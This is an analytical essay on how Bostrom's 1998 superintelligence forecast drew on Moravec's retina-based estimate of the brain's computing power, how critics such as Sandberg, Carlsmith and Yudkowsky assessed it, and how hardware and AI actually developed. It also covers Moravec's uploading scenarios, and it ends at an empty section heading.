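# Nick Bostrom's use of Hans Moravec in "How Long Before Superintelligence?" (1998)

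## How much computing power the brain needs: Moravec's retina estimate and Bostrom's range

Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) outlines the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century. Bostrom, then a philosopher at the London School of Economics, finished a first version in December 1997. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. The definition doesn't specify what the intellect runs on or whether it has experiences. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which outdo any single person at some tasks but are not intellects.

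Bostrom starts from a range of estimates for how much computing a human brain does, and the paper's arrival dates, from 2004 to 2024, follow from that range. The lower end comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who had worked on computer vision since the early 1970s. Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) had already forecast human-level machines from the falling price of computers.

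Bostrom measures computing power in operations per second (ops), where one teraops (Tops) is a trillion (10^12) ops. Moravec uses MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is not quite the same as an operation, but Bostrom treats them as equal, so Moravec's 100 million MIPS becomes 10^14 ops, or 100 Tops.

### From counting switches to copying the retina

The 10^14 figure was Moravec's third estimate, and Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) describes how the number grew. In the early 1970s Moravec was programming a PDP-10 mainframe to see in stereo and found it far too slow to do even that in real time. The orthodox view, held by Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, was that existing computers were sufficient for human-level intelligence and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. To quantify the shortfall, Moravec estimated how many switching operations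 the brain performs, compared them with switching in computer circuits, and got about 10^12 ops. The computers available to AI researchers did 10^6 ops.

For *Mind Children*, Moravec made a new estimate from the retina, a piece of nervous tissue whose job researchers already understood. Matching its edge and motion detection would take 10^9 ops, and scaling up by the number of neurons gave 10^13 for the whole brain. The 1991 essay *The Universal Robot* repeats that figure. In the 1990s, while writing the successor book *Robot*, Moravec scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. That gave 10^14. The retina figure had not changed, so the tenfold increase came entirely from scaling by volume rather than neuron count.

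Bostrom took the 10^14 from a web preview of the new book, Moravec's *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998). The retina, as Moravec describes it there, is a paper-thin layer of tissue at the back of the eyeball with about 100 million neurons. A million nerve fibres run from it to the brain, and each one signals differences of light in its own small patch of the image: an edge, or something moving. The retina seems to get through about ten of these million-point images every second. Robot vision programs, for their part, need about 100 instructions to make a single comparable detection. The rest is multiplication:

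- One image takes 10^6 detections × 100 instructions = 10^8 instructions.
- Ten images a second take 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- A brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it takes 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 ops.

The last step carries most of the risk of error. Moravec calls it "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, a later essay that scales by weight and arrives at almost the same number.

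Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the journal version of the chapter, checks the retina estimate against chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used specialised chips that did the work of a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, about 1/30 of the estimate for a whole brain. Moravec finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply 1/30 of his brain's power to chess, so he counts the closeness of their match as support for the retina estimate.

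The chess comparison is weak support because nobody had measured the 1/30 efficiency it assumes. If Kasparov's brain were one-third efficient at chess, the same match would imply a brain of 10^13 ops; at one in 3,000, it would imply 10^16. Moravec also offers a check based on memory capacity, which relies on a rough guess that each synapse (a junction between neurons) stores about one byte. A brain with 100 trillion synapses would then hold 100 million megabytes. Computers have long had about one megabyte for each MIPS, and on these figures the brain has the same ratio.

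### Why 10^17 is a ceiling and 10^14 a floor

Bostrom's upper figure, the synapse estimate, comes from counting parts and signals:

10^11 neurons × 5×10^3 synapses per neuron × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5×10^17

Bostrom rounds this to 10^17. The product is strictly in bits per second, and Bostrom counts each bit as one operation without further argument.

Bostrom holds that the true value cannot be much higher than this and might be much lower. The multiplication treats every signal as new information, but large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a message to rise above the noise, so many of the signals are redundant. On the other hand, some neurons respond to the exact timing of their inputs, and a simulation with steps of one millisecond instead of ten would need ten times the computing power. Bostrom does not raise the figure to account for this, because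 the other numbers in the calculation already look too high.

The retina estimate gives the lower end of the range because it assumes the best case for the programmer, in which a well-written program produces the same output as the neurons with the least computation possible, without simulating them. Bostrom grants that very advanced optimisation might get below 10^14 ops but thinks the entrance level is probably not lower.

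Bostrom's argument for trusting the figure gives a reason to think 10^14 ops is enough for the whole brain, but no reason to think that less would fail. He reasons that the retina is unlikely to be more redundant than the cortex, the brain's outer layer, where most higher thinking goes on. Edge extraction is a low-level task, so evolution and learning have presumably had more chance to optimise it. If so, an average piece of cortex does less useful computing than a piece of retina of the same size, and the whole brain needs 10^14 ops or fewer.

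Dividing 10^14 operations per second among 10^11 neurons leaves 1,000 for each. Moravec concedes that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. His estimate is for programs that imitate what about a thousand neurons do together. Such a group gets a million operations per second, the same as the synapse estimate gives a single neuron.

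Bostrom acknowledges that researchers might not be able to write such programs in time. He considers it plausible that by the time neuroscientists can connect artificial neurons so that they do what a brain does, they will also know how to replace whole thousand-neuron modules with programs that need less computing power. But if they have to build a whole brain before they can learn to build the modules, the saving will come only after human-level AI. Hardware at the lower bound would then not be enough for the first project that copied the brain.

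Bostrom added two pieces of evidence in a postscript of October 2005. A functional copy of early auditory processing had yielded the same estimate of 10^14 operations per second (ops) for the whole brain. This gives the estimate some support, though early auditory processing is also peripheral sensory work and so shares the retina's main weakness as a sample. The second piece of evidence was Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM to simulate 10,000 neurons in fine biological detail on a machine capable of 22.8×10^12 ops. Bostrom estimated that simulating a whole brain at that level of detail would take about 2×10^19 ops, a hundred times the synapse estimate. Scaling up to the paper's own figure of 10^11 neurons actually gives 2×10^20. Bostrom did not raise the upper end of his range. A working simulation at that level of detail would prove that this much computing power was sufficient, but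 a less detailed one might work as well.

### A neuron count that Moravec did not use

Bostrom significantly misreports how Moravec reached 10^14. The paper describes a method that takes "some part of the cortex" whose function computers can already replicate, works out the average processing capacity of a neuron there, and multiplies it by the number of neurons in the brain. Bostrom writes that Moravec did this calculation with data about the retina. The passage is already in the draft of 10 December (Bostrom 1997), and Bostrom kept it in the later revision.

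Moravec scaled by volume, but Bostrom describes the calculation as scaling by number of neurons. With Moravec's figures, that calculation gives 10 operations per second for each retinal neuron (10^9 ops divided by 10^8 neurons). Multiplying by the brain's 10^11 neurons gives 10^12 ops, or 1 Tops. Bostrom reports that the fastest supercomputer in December 1997 already ran at 1.5 Tops. By the method in the paper, then, the hardware for a human-level mind already existed when Bostrom finished the draft, and the range should have run from 10^12 to 10^17 ops.

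The two results differ by a factor of a hundred because one scales from retina to brain by volume and the other by neuron count. On Moravec's figures, the brain has 100,000 times the volume of the retina but only 1,000 times as many neurons, so the average brain neuron takes up a hundred times as much room as a retinal one. Scaling by volume therefore gives it a hundred times as much computing power. Perhaps Bostrom combined the method of *Mind Children*, which scaled by neuron count, with the number from the later book.

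The paper correctly quotes Moravec's published figure of 10^14, which Bostrom later reused in the simulation argument. But it doesn't state the assumption behind the figure, that computing power is proportional to the bulk of the tissue. The word "cortex" also obscures the fact that the retina, though part of the brain in a broad sense, is in the eye and not part of the cortex. Extrapolating from sensory tissue to the tissue that does the thinking is the step most open to challenge.

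### Sandberg's objections and Moravec's replies

Anders Sandberg, whom Bostrom thanks in his paper for suggestions, challenged that step in March 1998 in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, by Robin Hanson and others. He argued that the retina may be a biased sample because it is highly optimised and stereotyped. It also has to be flat to do its job, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network and might pack in significantly more computing.

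Sandberg also rejected volume as a measure and preferred to count neurons, because the tissues differ in structure and in the constraints on them. With 10^11 to 10^12 neurons, the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, whereas Moravec multiplied by 100,000. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's 100 million MIPS might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but a smaller multiplier lowers the estimate. Multiplying 10^9 ops by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 10^12 to 10^13 ops, which is one or two orders of magnitude below Moravec's figure. Moravec's reply does not mention this error.

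Sandberg's independent estimate is 10^16 ops, a hundred times the retina estimate. The cortex has about 30 billion cells, arranged in columns of around 100 neurons that each represent a single state, which gives roughly 10^8 columns. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10^14 links between columns, and at 100 spikes per second they carry 10^16 events per second. Sandberg's total assumes one instruction per event. It is sensitive to rounding because the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns. Dividing 30 billion by 100 gives 3×10^8 columns, and using that unrounded number raises the total to about 10^17, the top of Bostrom's range.

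Moravec accepted that the retina is untypical and said that another structure would serve better if there were convincing computer analogues for it. But he defended scaling by volume. He argued that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, using the same energy and materials, so it should maximise computing per unit of volume rather than per neuron. A neuron with ten thousand synapses might compute as much as fifty small ones. The estimate of 10^14 could be biased in either direction. It would be too high if the retina is unusually dense in computation, as it may be because it matters so much to survival and has to be so thin. It would be too low if the need to be transparent kept evolution from using better designs that were available to the rest of the brain.

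Moravec dismissed the column estimate and every other count of switching events, including the method behind the 1970s figure, because "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". The main strength of the retina estimate is that it starts from that final computation. When another commentator, Paul Hughes, complained that Moravec ignored the microtubules inside neurons, Moravec could answer that the comparison begins with the output of the whole retina, so the total already includes any mechanism that contributes. This answer holds for the retina, but it holds for the cortex only if the same mechanisms do about the same amount of work there, and neither side had evidence on that.

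### Carlsmith's review

The fullest later assessment is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith counts in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), which can be read as ops at this level of rounding. He applies different yardsticks to Moravec's figure of 10^9 for the retina, and to two neural networks that other researchers had trained to predict the firing of retinal cells. Carlsmith roughly estimates that those networks, scaled to a whole retina, would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

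| Scaled by | Brain-to-retina ratio | Whole brain, from Moravec's 10^9 | Whole brain, from the neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^18 |
| Volume or mass | 4×10^3 to 10^5 | 4×10^12 to 10^14 | 4×10^16 to 10^19 |
| Energy use | 4×10^3 | 4×10^12 | 4×10^16 to 4×10^17 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^20 |

Moravec's 10^14 is the top of the volume line. The bottom of that line comes from a larger measurement of the retina, 0.4 cubic centimetres, which cuts the ratio to about 4,000. The energy line is awkward for Moravec as well. The defence of volume against Sandberg rested partly on metabolic cost, yet scaling by energy directly gives a twenty-fifth of the published figure. (Carlsmith dates the 10^14 to *Mind Children*, where by Moravec's own account the number was 10^13.)

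The choice of yardstick matters less than what one thinks the retina does. Moravec counted only the computing needed to detect edges and motion. Neuroscientists have since found that the retina also anticipates where a moving object is going, signals when an expected flash fails to come, adapts to changes in light, and dampens vision while the eye jumps. Carlsmith doubts that these extra functions explain the gap of four or five orders of magnitude between Moravec's 10^9 and the estimates from neural networks. The networks perform a different task, predicting the spikes of individual cells, and may well use far more computing than that task requires. Carlsmith counts their results as weak evidence for higher figures and gives estimates scaled up from the retina less weight than those based on the brain's mechanisms. The reasons include some that Sandberg had raised, as well as the retina's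 lower connectivity and limited capacity to change with experience.

Bostrom's synapse estimate is a mechanistic one, and Carlsmith objects that its rate of 100 signals per second across the average synapse is too high. Carlsmith cites a study of the brain's energy use, which found that an average of even 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith's own range of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second would reduce Bostrom's upper estimate from 2.5×10^17 to between 2.5×10^14 and 2.5×10^15, close to Moravec's figure.

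Carlsmith's own range is nevertheless 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The upper end allows up to 100 operations for each spike at a synapse, to cover learning and the synapse's finer behaviour. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and puts the chance of needing more than 10^21 below 10%. Bostrom's 1998 range fits inside Carlsmith's, and only Bostrom's lower end looks a little high.

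A further problem with that lower end is that Carlsmith's methods do not yield minimums. Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough to cross the river but not whether a better design could use fewer. Markus Meister, who studies the retina at the California Institute of Technology, takes a similar view in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019). Meister sees nothing particularly simple about the retina compared with other neural circuits, and is sympathetic to scaling up from it to set an upper limit on the difficulty of simulating a brain. Meister expects human-level AI to use methods better suited to silicon and to need less computing power.

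## When the hardware would arrive: the forecast and what happened

Bostrom estimates when the world's fastest computer will reach each end of the range of 10^14 to 10^17 ops. He starts from the 1.5 Tops machine of December 1997 and applies Moore's law, which began as Gordon Moore's 1965 observation that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year. Bostrom notes that the law has no single agreed wording, and restates it as exponential growth in the computing power that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. He uses two doubling times, the customary 18 months and the 12 months that the latest data suggested.

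### From 1.5 Tops to a date

| Target | Doublings needed | At 12 months each | At 18 months each | Dates Bostrom printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 ops (retina estimate) | 6.1 | start of 2004 | start of 2007 | 2004 to 2008 |
| 10^17 ops (synapse estimate) | 16.0 | start of 2014 | start of 2022 | 2015 to 2024 |

Three of the four printed dates are a year or two later than the arithmetic gives. Bostrom doesn't show his working, but all four dates follow if he rounded up to whole doublings and used the unrounded synapse estimate of 2.5×10^17. Seven doublings from December 1997 end in December 2004 if each takes 12 months, or in mid-2008 if each takes 18. Eighteen doublings end in December 2015 or December 2024.

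These dates are for the best experimental supercomputers. Bostrom allows up to ten more years for AI researchers to get machines as powerful. In the slowest case, that means 2034, just past the "first third" of the century given in the paper's abstract.

He also says that Moore's law probably has little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or 2012. Growth might well continue after that, but the law would no longer be a reason to expect it. Moravec's retina estimate puts the hardware's arrival within that period, but the dates for the synapse estimate all fall after 2012, so they are much less secure by Bostrom's own standard. He supports these later dates with a survey of technologies then in development, such as stacked chips and X-ray lithography, and with the remark that he knows of no direct reason for the trend to stop.

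### Moravec's thousand-dollar test

Moravec estimated the date of the same event from the price of computing power. He plotted the computing power that $1,000 bought in 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. This amount rose a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940, and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980. The doubling time was two years in the decades after the Second World War, 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months by the late 1990s. Moravec's points curve upwards on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth would be a straight line.

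Moravec argued that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than humans, which he took to mean a "brain" for about $1,000. He expected that to happen in the 2020s. A personal computer in 1997 ran at a little over 100 MIPS, so reaching 100 million MIPS would take about twenty doublings. At one doubling a year, computers would get there around 2017, and at one every 18 months, around 2027, so the forecast allowed for some slowing.

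In Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), the interviewer told Moravec that human-level robots had been forty years off in 1988 and were still forty years off in 1998. Moravec replied that he had raised the computing requirement and cut the acceptable price from $10,000 to $1,000, but that the date for the hardware had still moved from 2030 to about 2025 because computers were improving faster than before. He expected the robots themselves to take longer, allowing ten years for each of four generations, comparable to a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human, though he thought vigorous developers might complete all four in under thirty years.

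The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's target, but he did not think anyone would use them for AI. He saw little reason to tie up a $20 million machine imitating one person, when people are plentiful and physicists have no substitute for the machine. In the 1998 commentary by Hanson and others, David Villa objected that it would be worth the money just to prove that human-level AI was possible. He added that if $20 million came close to human level, $30 or $40 million might produce a machine that exceeded it and could then improve itself. Moravec replied that the cost would be at least hundreds of millions, and that nobody with that much money saw enough need for AI or enough chance of success. Computing power increases only in proportion to spending but grows exponentially over time, and he preferred to go on "hacking patiently towards AI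 around 2020" than to campaign for a crash project that might save a few years.

Villa's view has held up better. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* lists Nvidia, Microsoft Azure, SoftBank and the translation company DeepL among the owners of AI installations that now rank with the world's largest computers. Bostrom's rule fits this better than Moravec's. Bostrom started from the best supercomputer and added a delay that he expected to shrink as funders took an interest, to under ten years if funding agencies came to appreciate what AI could do.

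### Stuck at 1 MIPS

Anyone forecasting human-level AI in 1998 had to explain why forty years of work had produced so little. Bostrom took his explanation from Moravec, in a long quotation from the book preview that also supplied the 10^14, Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998). Computing power per dollar had risen quickly for decades, but the money available for each AI researcher's machine had fallen just as quickly. In the mid-1960s researchers used $10 million computers, in the 1970s $1 million computers, in the early 1980s $100,000 minicomputers and in the late 1980s $10,000 workstations. All of them ran at about 1 MIPS, which Moravec equates with the brain of an insect. (Moravec's text has computer power per dollar falling, a slip that Bostrom corrects in brackets.)

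The stall ended around 1990, when a low-end personal computer delivered 1 MIPS for $1,000 and there was no reason to buy anything cheaper. From then on, AI programs benefited from every improvement in computers. By Moravec's count, the computing power available to them doubled yearly, to 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998. The results included machines that transcribed speech, vans that drove themselves across the country, and a program that proved a conjecture in algebra after mathematicians had failed for sixty years. Chess programs were the visible exception to the stall. They improved throughout it, which fits the account because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity.

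Bostrom infers that the failures of the 1970s and 1980s are weak evidence about the future. If AI needs at least 10^14 ops and researchers had 10^6, they would have failed whether or not their ideas were good. That is a fair answer to someone who treats past failure as proof that AI is impossible. But Bostrom also says that "the cause" of the stagnation is known and is no longer present, which does not follow. A shortage of computing power would have been enough to stop AI, but that does not rule out a shortage of ideas as well, which cheaper hardware would not fix.

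### Was speed the bottleneck?

McCarthy had made that objection twenty years earlier, to the first version of Moravec's argument. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times as powerful, a thousand times the increase Moravec was asking for. He granted that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold increase, but he called the claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known "simply false". He also proposed a test, based on Moravec's own estimate that the laboratory's computer could fully process a million-point picture in 160,000 seconds, or about two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if brute force could solve vision, he should be able to show it.

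In 1998 Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to determine the pace of AI progress. If it was the typical researcher's, then a government could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it was the best machine that anyone in AI had, Moravec needed to show that its power had also not grown. Hanson thought that some researchers had used Connection Machines, which were large parallel computers, before 1990. Moravec replied that in 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways of running a robot program on a Connection Machine and never got more than about 40 MIPS, while the workstation on his desk gave 20.

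Moravec gave an example of how dismissing researchers could bring the date forward. A thousand researchers with 100-MIPS computers that double in power every year would each have 100 million MIPS in year 20. If seven-eighths of them are dismissed and the rest share the savings, the date moves to year 17, and with only ten researchers left it moves to year 14. But he didn't believe ten people could get through the necessary trial and error in that time. Hanson replied that the model needed to include how discoveries depend on the number of researchers as well as on their machines. If adding workers never reduced what each one achieved, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then immediately hire millions of people.

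Moravec still called computing power the pacing factor "under current circumstances", but he conceded that other bottlenecks would take over at the extremes.

Hanson's other objection was to the evidence. Progress had followed computer speed in chess, vision, speech and handwriting, but many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed to need so much computing. Those researchers had worked on problems where the obstacle seemed to be how much a program knew, so success in the first group of fields was no evidence about the second. Moravec replied that McCarthy and the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had made a "giant mistake" in trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought. He said that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. When Hanson asked whether faster computers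 would help to acquire the knowledge, Moravec pointed to a future robot industry, rather than to speed, as the means of gathering the data.

Wlodzislaw Duch, who worked on computational intelligence at Nicholas Copernicus University in Poland, cited the Fifth Generation project, which had achieved little despite advertising how many logical inferences per second its machines would make. Duch wrote that speed was necessary but so was the right structure, and that nobody knew how to represent common sense. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, while AI had been working with a hundred-millionth of the computing power he thought a brain needed. The comparison makes it hard to believe that early researchers could have succeeded by better programming alone, but it leaves open Duch's question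 of what to program once the power is there.

### Bostrom's plan for the software

Bostrom proposed learning the brain's methods and building a machine that uses them. The machine would start out like an infant and learn from cameras, microphones and human teachers. He thought there might be little to discover, because the cortex seems to be general-purpose tissue that experience shapes. When researchers rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features, and people blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. Bostrom supposed that the brain might have as few as two or three learning rules. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough in about fifteen years, by 2012.

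Bostrom expected less of backpropagation, the standard method of training artificial neural networks, which adjusts each connection by working backwards from the error in the network's output. He wrote that it works for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", and that it was unclear where the detailed error signals would come from outside specialised tasks.

Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow quickly after human-level AI. Faster chips would speed up the same program, AIs would help design better AIs, funding would rise, and one machine could copy a skill from another without repeating the training.

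### The hardware came on time

Bostrom added four postscripts as the dates approached. In October 1998 he noted an order for a 10 Tops machine at $85 million; the paper itself had mentioned a 3 Tops machine for $94 million. In August 2000 hardware seemed to be ahead of schedule, and IBM was planning a computer, Blue Gene, that would exceed 10^15 ops in about 2005. By October 2005 the machine IBM had built, Blue Gene/L, had reached 260 Tops. That was about a quarter of the planned speed, but it exceeded the retina estimate, and the date was near the early end of the 2004 to 2008 range.

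A supercomputer first exceeded the synapse estimate in June 2018, when the American machine Summit took first place in the world ranking at 122 petaflop/s, or 1.22×10^17 ops. The previous leader, China's Sunway TaihuLight, was just below the estimate at 93 petaflop/s. Bostrom's range was 2015 to 2024, the middle of which was 2019 or 2020. According to TOP500 (2026), which publishes the ranking, the leader in November 2026 is LineShine in Shenzhen, at 2.198×10^18 ops, about 22 times the rounded synapse estimate.

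| Date | Fastest computer | Ops | Average doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1997 | Bostrom's baseline | 1.5×10^12 | |
| October 2005 | Blue Gene/L | 2.6×10^14 | 13 months |
| June 2018 | Summit | 1.2×10^17 | 17 months |
| June 2026 | LineShine | 2.2×10^18 | 23 months |

Growth slowed, whereas Moravec's price curve had suggested it would keep accelerating. Bostrom's caution about relying on Moore's law after 2012 was reasonable, though his dates held up because he had allowed for a doubling time of 18 months. He was luckier in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000), which assumes a doubling every two years and has the fastest computer reaching 10^17 ops before 2019. That date depends on Blue Gene running at 10^15 ops in 2005. Starting from Blue Gene's actual speed, two-year doublings would have taken until 2023 to reach 10^17, but growth up to 2018 was faster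 than Bostrom assumed, which offset the overestimate of Blue Gene's speed.

Moravec's price forecast was also fairly accurate. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 for $999, performs about 5.6×10^13 single-precision operations per second, and more than 10^14 at the lower precision that neural networks can use. The card needs a computer around it, and one of its operations is not quite equivalent to one of Moravec's general-purpose instructions, but $1,000 buys roughly the retina estimate in the decade he named. The essayist Gwern (2026) calls the forecast "remarkably accurate" in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, a list drafted with the help of AI models, but credits him with the easier 1988 target of 10^13 ops.

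### The software came from somewhere else

The lower hardware target had been met by October 2005, but Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI then or in March 2008. In the last postscript, he explained that by outlining "the case for" superintelligence by 2033, he had never meant to deny that there was a case against it. All things considered, he put the probability of superintelligence by that date at less than 50%.

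Bostrom was right that a general learning method with little built-in knowledge could achieve a great deal, but the breakthrough came from backpropagation, which he had rated poorly. Today's language models are neural networks with billions of connections, trained by backpropagation to predict the next word in ordinary text. The text contains the correct next word, so it provides the error signal that training requires. Neuroscientists had not worked out the brain's learning rules by 2012, but AI developers did not need them.

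Moravec misjudged this too. In 1998 he wrote that, for robots, more specialised ways of organising control and learning seemed much better than neural nets. In 2026, at 77, he gave his first interview in many years, recounted in *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. He had expected engineers to write advanced AI as a set of purpose-built modules, and neural networks had looked to him like a cargo cult, a copy of a structure that nobody understood. Geoffrey Hinton was developing them on the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s. Moravec had also expected AI to advance through robots, from lizard-level to human-level intelligence, but language models learned to write and program while robots lagged behind. He says his current robot vacuum cleaner is the first to do what he expected of one in the 1980s.

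The retina and synapse estimates behind both forecasts also cover only the computing needed to run a mind, and modern AI needs far more computing to train a model than to run it. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3×10^23 operations. A machine as fast as the retina estimate would have needed a century for that. The same machine has the raw speed to run GPT-3 at a few hundred words a second, because the model uses about 3.5×10^11 operations to produce each word or piece of a word.

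Moravec partly anticipated this. He predicted that large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, would process the training data once, and that manufacturers would copy the result into every robot. A computer that powerful, running at 10^17 ops, could have trained GPT-3 in about five weeks, though later models have taken much more computation. But he did not account for this training in his dates, which depend on the $1,000 machine. Bostrom's infant machine would have used a similar amount of computation over a longer time, since twenty years of learning at 10^14 to 10^17 ops comes to between 6×10^22 and 6×10^25 operations.

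### Yudkowsky's attack

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects this way of forecasting in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay published by MIRI (2021). The essay opens with a mock history in which Moravec announces in 1988 that strong AI will arrive in about 2010. Yudkowsky argues that a brain and an AI use computing power so differently that you can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would have predicted when AI would arrive from the year in which engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts.

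The mock history is unfair to Moravec. *Mind Children* projected that, on the existing trend, a $10 million supercomputer would be powerful enough for a humanlike machine before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would be as powerful by 2030. This was a forecast about hardware, and it was close. Computing power is also more relevant to AI than watts are. Moravec had seen vision, speech and chess programs improve as the computers running them improved, and neural networks have since improved with scale in much the same way.

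Yudkowsky's objection does weaken the inference from hardware to minds. The fastest computer passed Moravec's figure in 2005, but there was no corresponding advance in AI that year. The brain estimates got the rough scale right, in that AI would need machines many millions of times as powerful as McCarthy's. They could not be used to predict which software would use that power or how much of it training would take, and a forecaster in 1998 who was wrong about either could have missed the date by decades.

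Moravec says in the 2026 interview that AI is broadly on track and won't take long. Other forecasters now give dates well within Bostrom's first third of the century. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, jefftk (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development, will start in 2027. If that estimate is roughly right, the date in Bostrom's 1998 abstract will have been a better forecast than the odds he gave it ten years later.

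## Uploading, simulated worlds and the argument from evolution

A computer as powerful as a brain could run a copy of one person's brain instead of an AI program. Moravec described this kind of uploading in *Mind Children* as an operation on a patient who stays awake, and his essay *Dualism Through Reductionism* goes through a version step by step. A robot surgeon opens the skull and selects a clump of about 100 neurons. It scans the clump without damaging it, writes a program that models the clump's behaviour, and runs the program on a computer beside the patient, with the same inputs as the neurons. The patient holds a button that switches the program in and the neurons out, and presses it a few times to check that nothing changes. The surgeon then makes the connection permanent, removes the neurons and moves on to the next clump. By the end, the skull is empty and the mind is running on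 the computer, without losing its train of thought at any point.

Some people will object that the surgeon has killed the patient and built an impostor. Moravec calls their view body identity, which ties a person to a particular body. He instead defends pattern identity, which holds that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and "the rest is mere jelly". He tests this view by imagining a machine that takes a traveller apart atom by atom and sends the description to two receivers. On his view, both of the people who step out are the traveller. If someone kills one of them at once, the person survives in the other. If both live separately for a year, they become two people, and killing either is murder.

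The surgery makes pattern identity easier to accept, because the patient never seems to die. But the button test can't show whether the patient's experience has changed, because a program that reproduces the neurons' outputs will make the patient report no change either way. The philosopher John Searle has argued that consciousness would fade away during such a replacement.

### From the operating table to a roadmap

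Moravec wanted uploading so that people could keep up with superintelligent machines, whereas Bostrom was interested in it as a way to create a superintelligence. In *Singularity*, a mailing-list post of September 1998, Bostrom argued that nanotechnology would make it possible to upload people and run them at high speed, so nobody would have to work out how to write intelligent software. In the 2005 postscript to *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he calls uploading "an extreme version of the bottom-up method". The upload would at first think like the original person, only faster, and improvements to its architecture might then make it think better. The postscript mentions Moravec only for the estimate of 10^14 ops.

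Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, treat uploading as an engineering problem. Their central hypothesis is that engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence. They would need a database of its parts and connections, and the local rules by which its state changes. This avoids the need for the scientific discoveries that Bostrom's 1998 plan relied on, but it also gives up the computational savings behind the retina estimate, because a programmer can't replace a thousand neurons with a shorter program without knowing what they do together.

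In their history of the idea, Sandberg and Bostrom write that Moravec's *Mind Children* was the first to popularise a technical scenario for emulating a mind. They credit the first careful analysis to a 1989 report by Ralph Merkle and trace the general idea back to earlier writers, including Arthur C. Clarke in a 1956 novel. They also cite Moravec for gradual replacement, which they consider unlikely to be the first method achieved. Moravec's essay offers three other methods for people who dislike the surgery involved, and the roadmap assesses similar proposals without attributing them to him.

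| Method in Moravec's essay | Sandberg and Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Replace the brain clump by clump | The equipment would have to scan a living, changing brain and connect to it at a scale below a micrometre, all while it worked |
| Scan the whole brain at once, without surgery | Only magnetic resonance imaging could work even in principle, and the movement of water in tissue limits it to about 7.7 micrometres, too coarse for synapses |
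| Wear a computer that learns to imitate you | A lifetime's recording holds under 2×10^14 bits, too few to fix the strengths and connections of at least 10^14 synapses |
| Wire a computer between the brain's hemispheres and let it take over | Extending a brain with outside software is not emulation, and its feasibility is unclear |

Sandberg and Bostrom point out that any technology that could gradually replace a brain could also scan one by taking it apart, which is easier. The first upload would then be a copy of a brain that no longer exists, without the unbroken consciousness that makes Moravec's operation reassuring. They leave open whether the copy would be the same person, and write that emulation would offer "digital immortality" only if someone can answer the concerns about identity.

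### Moravec's replayed history

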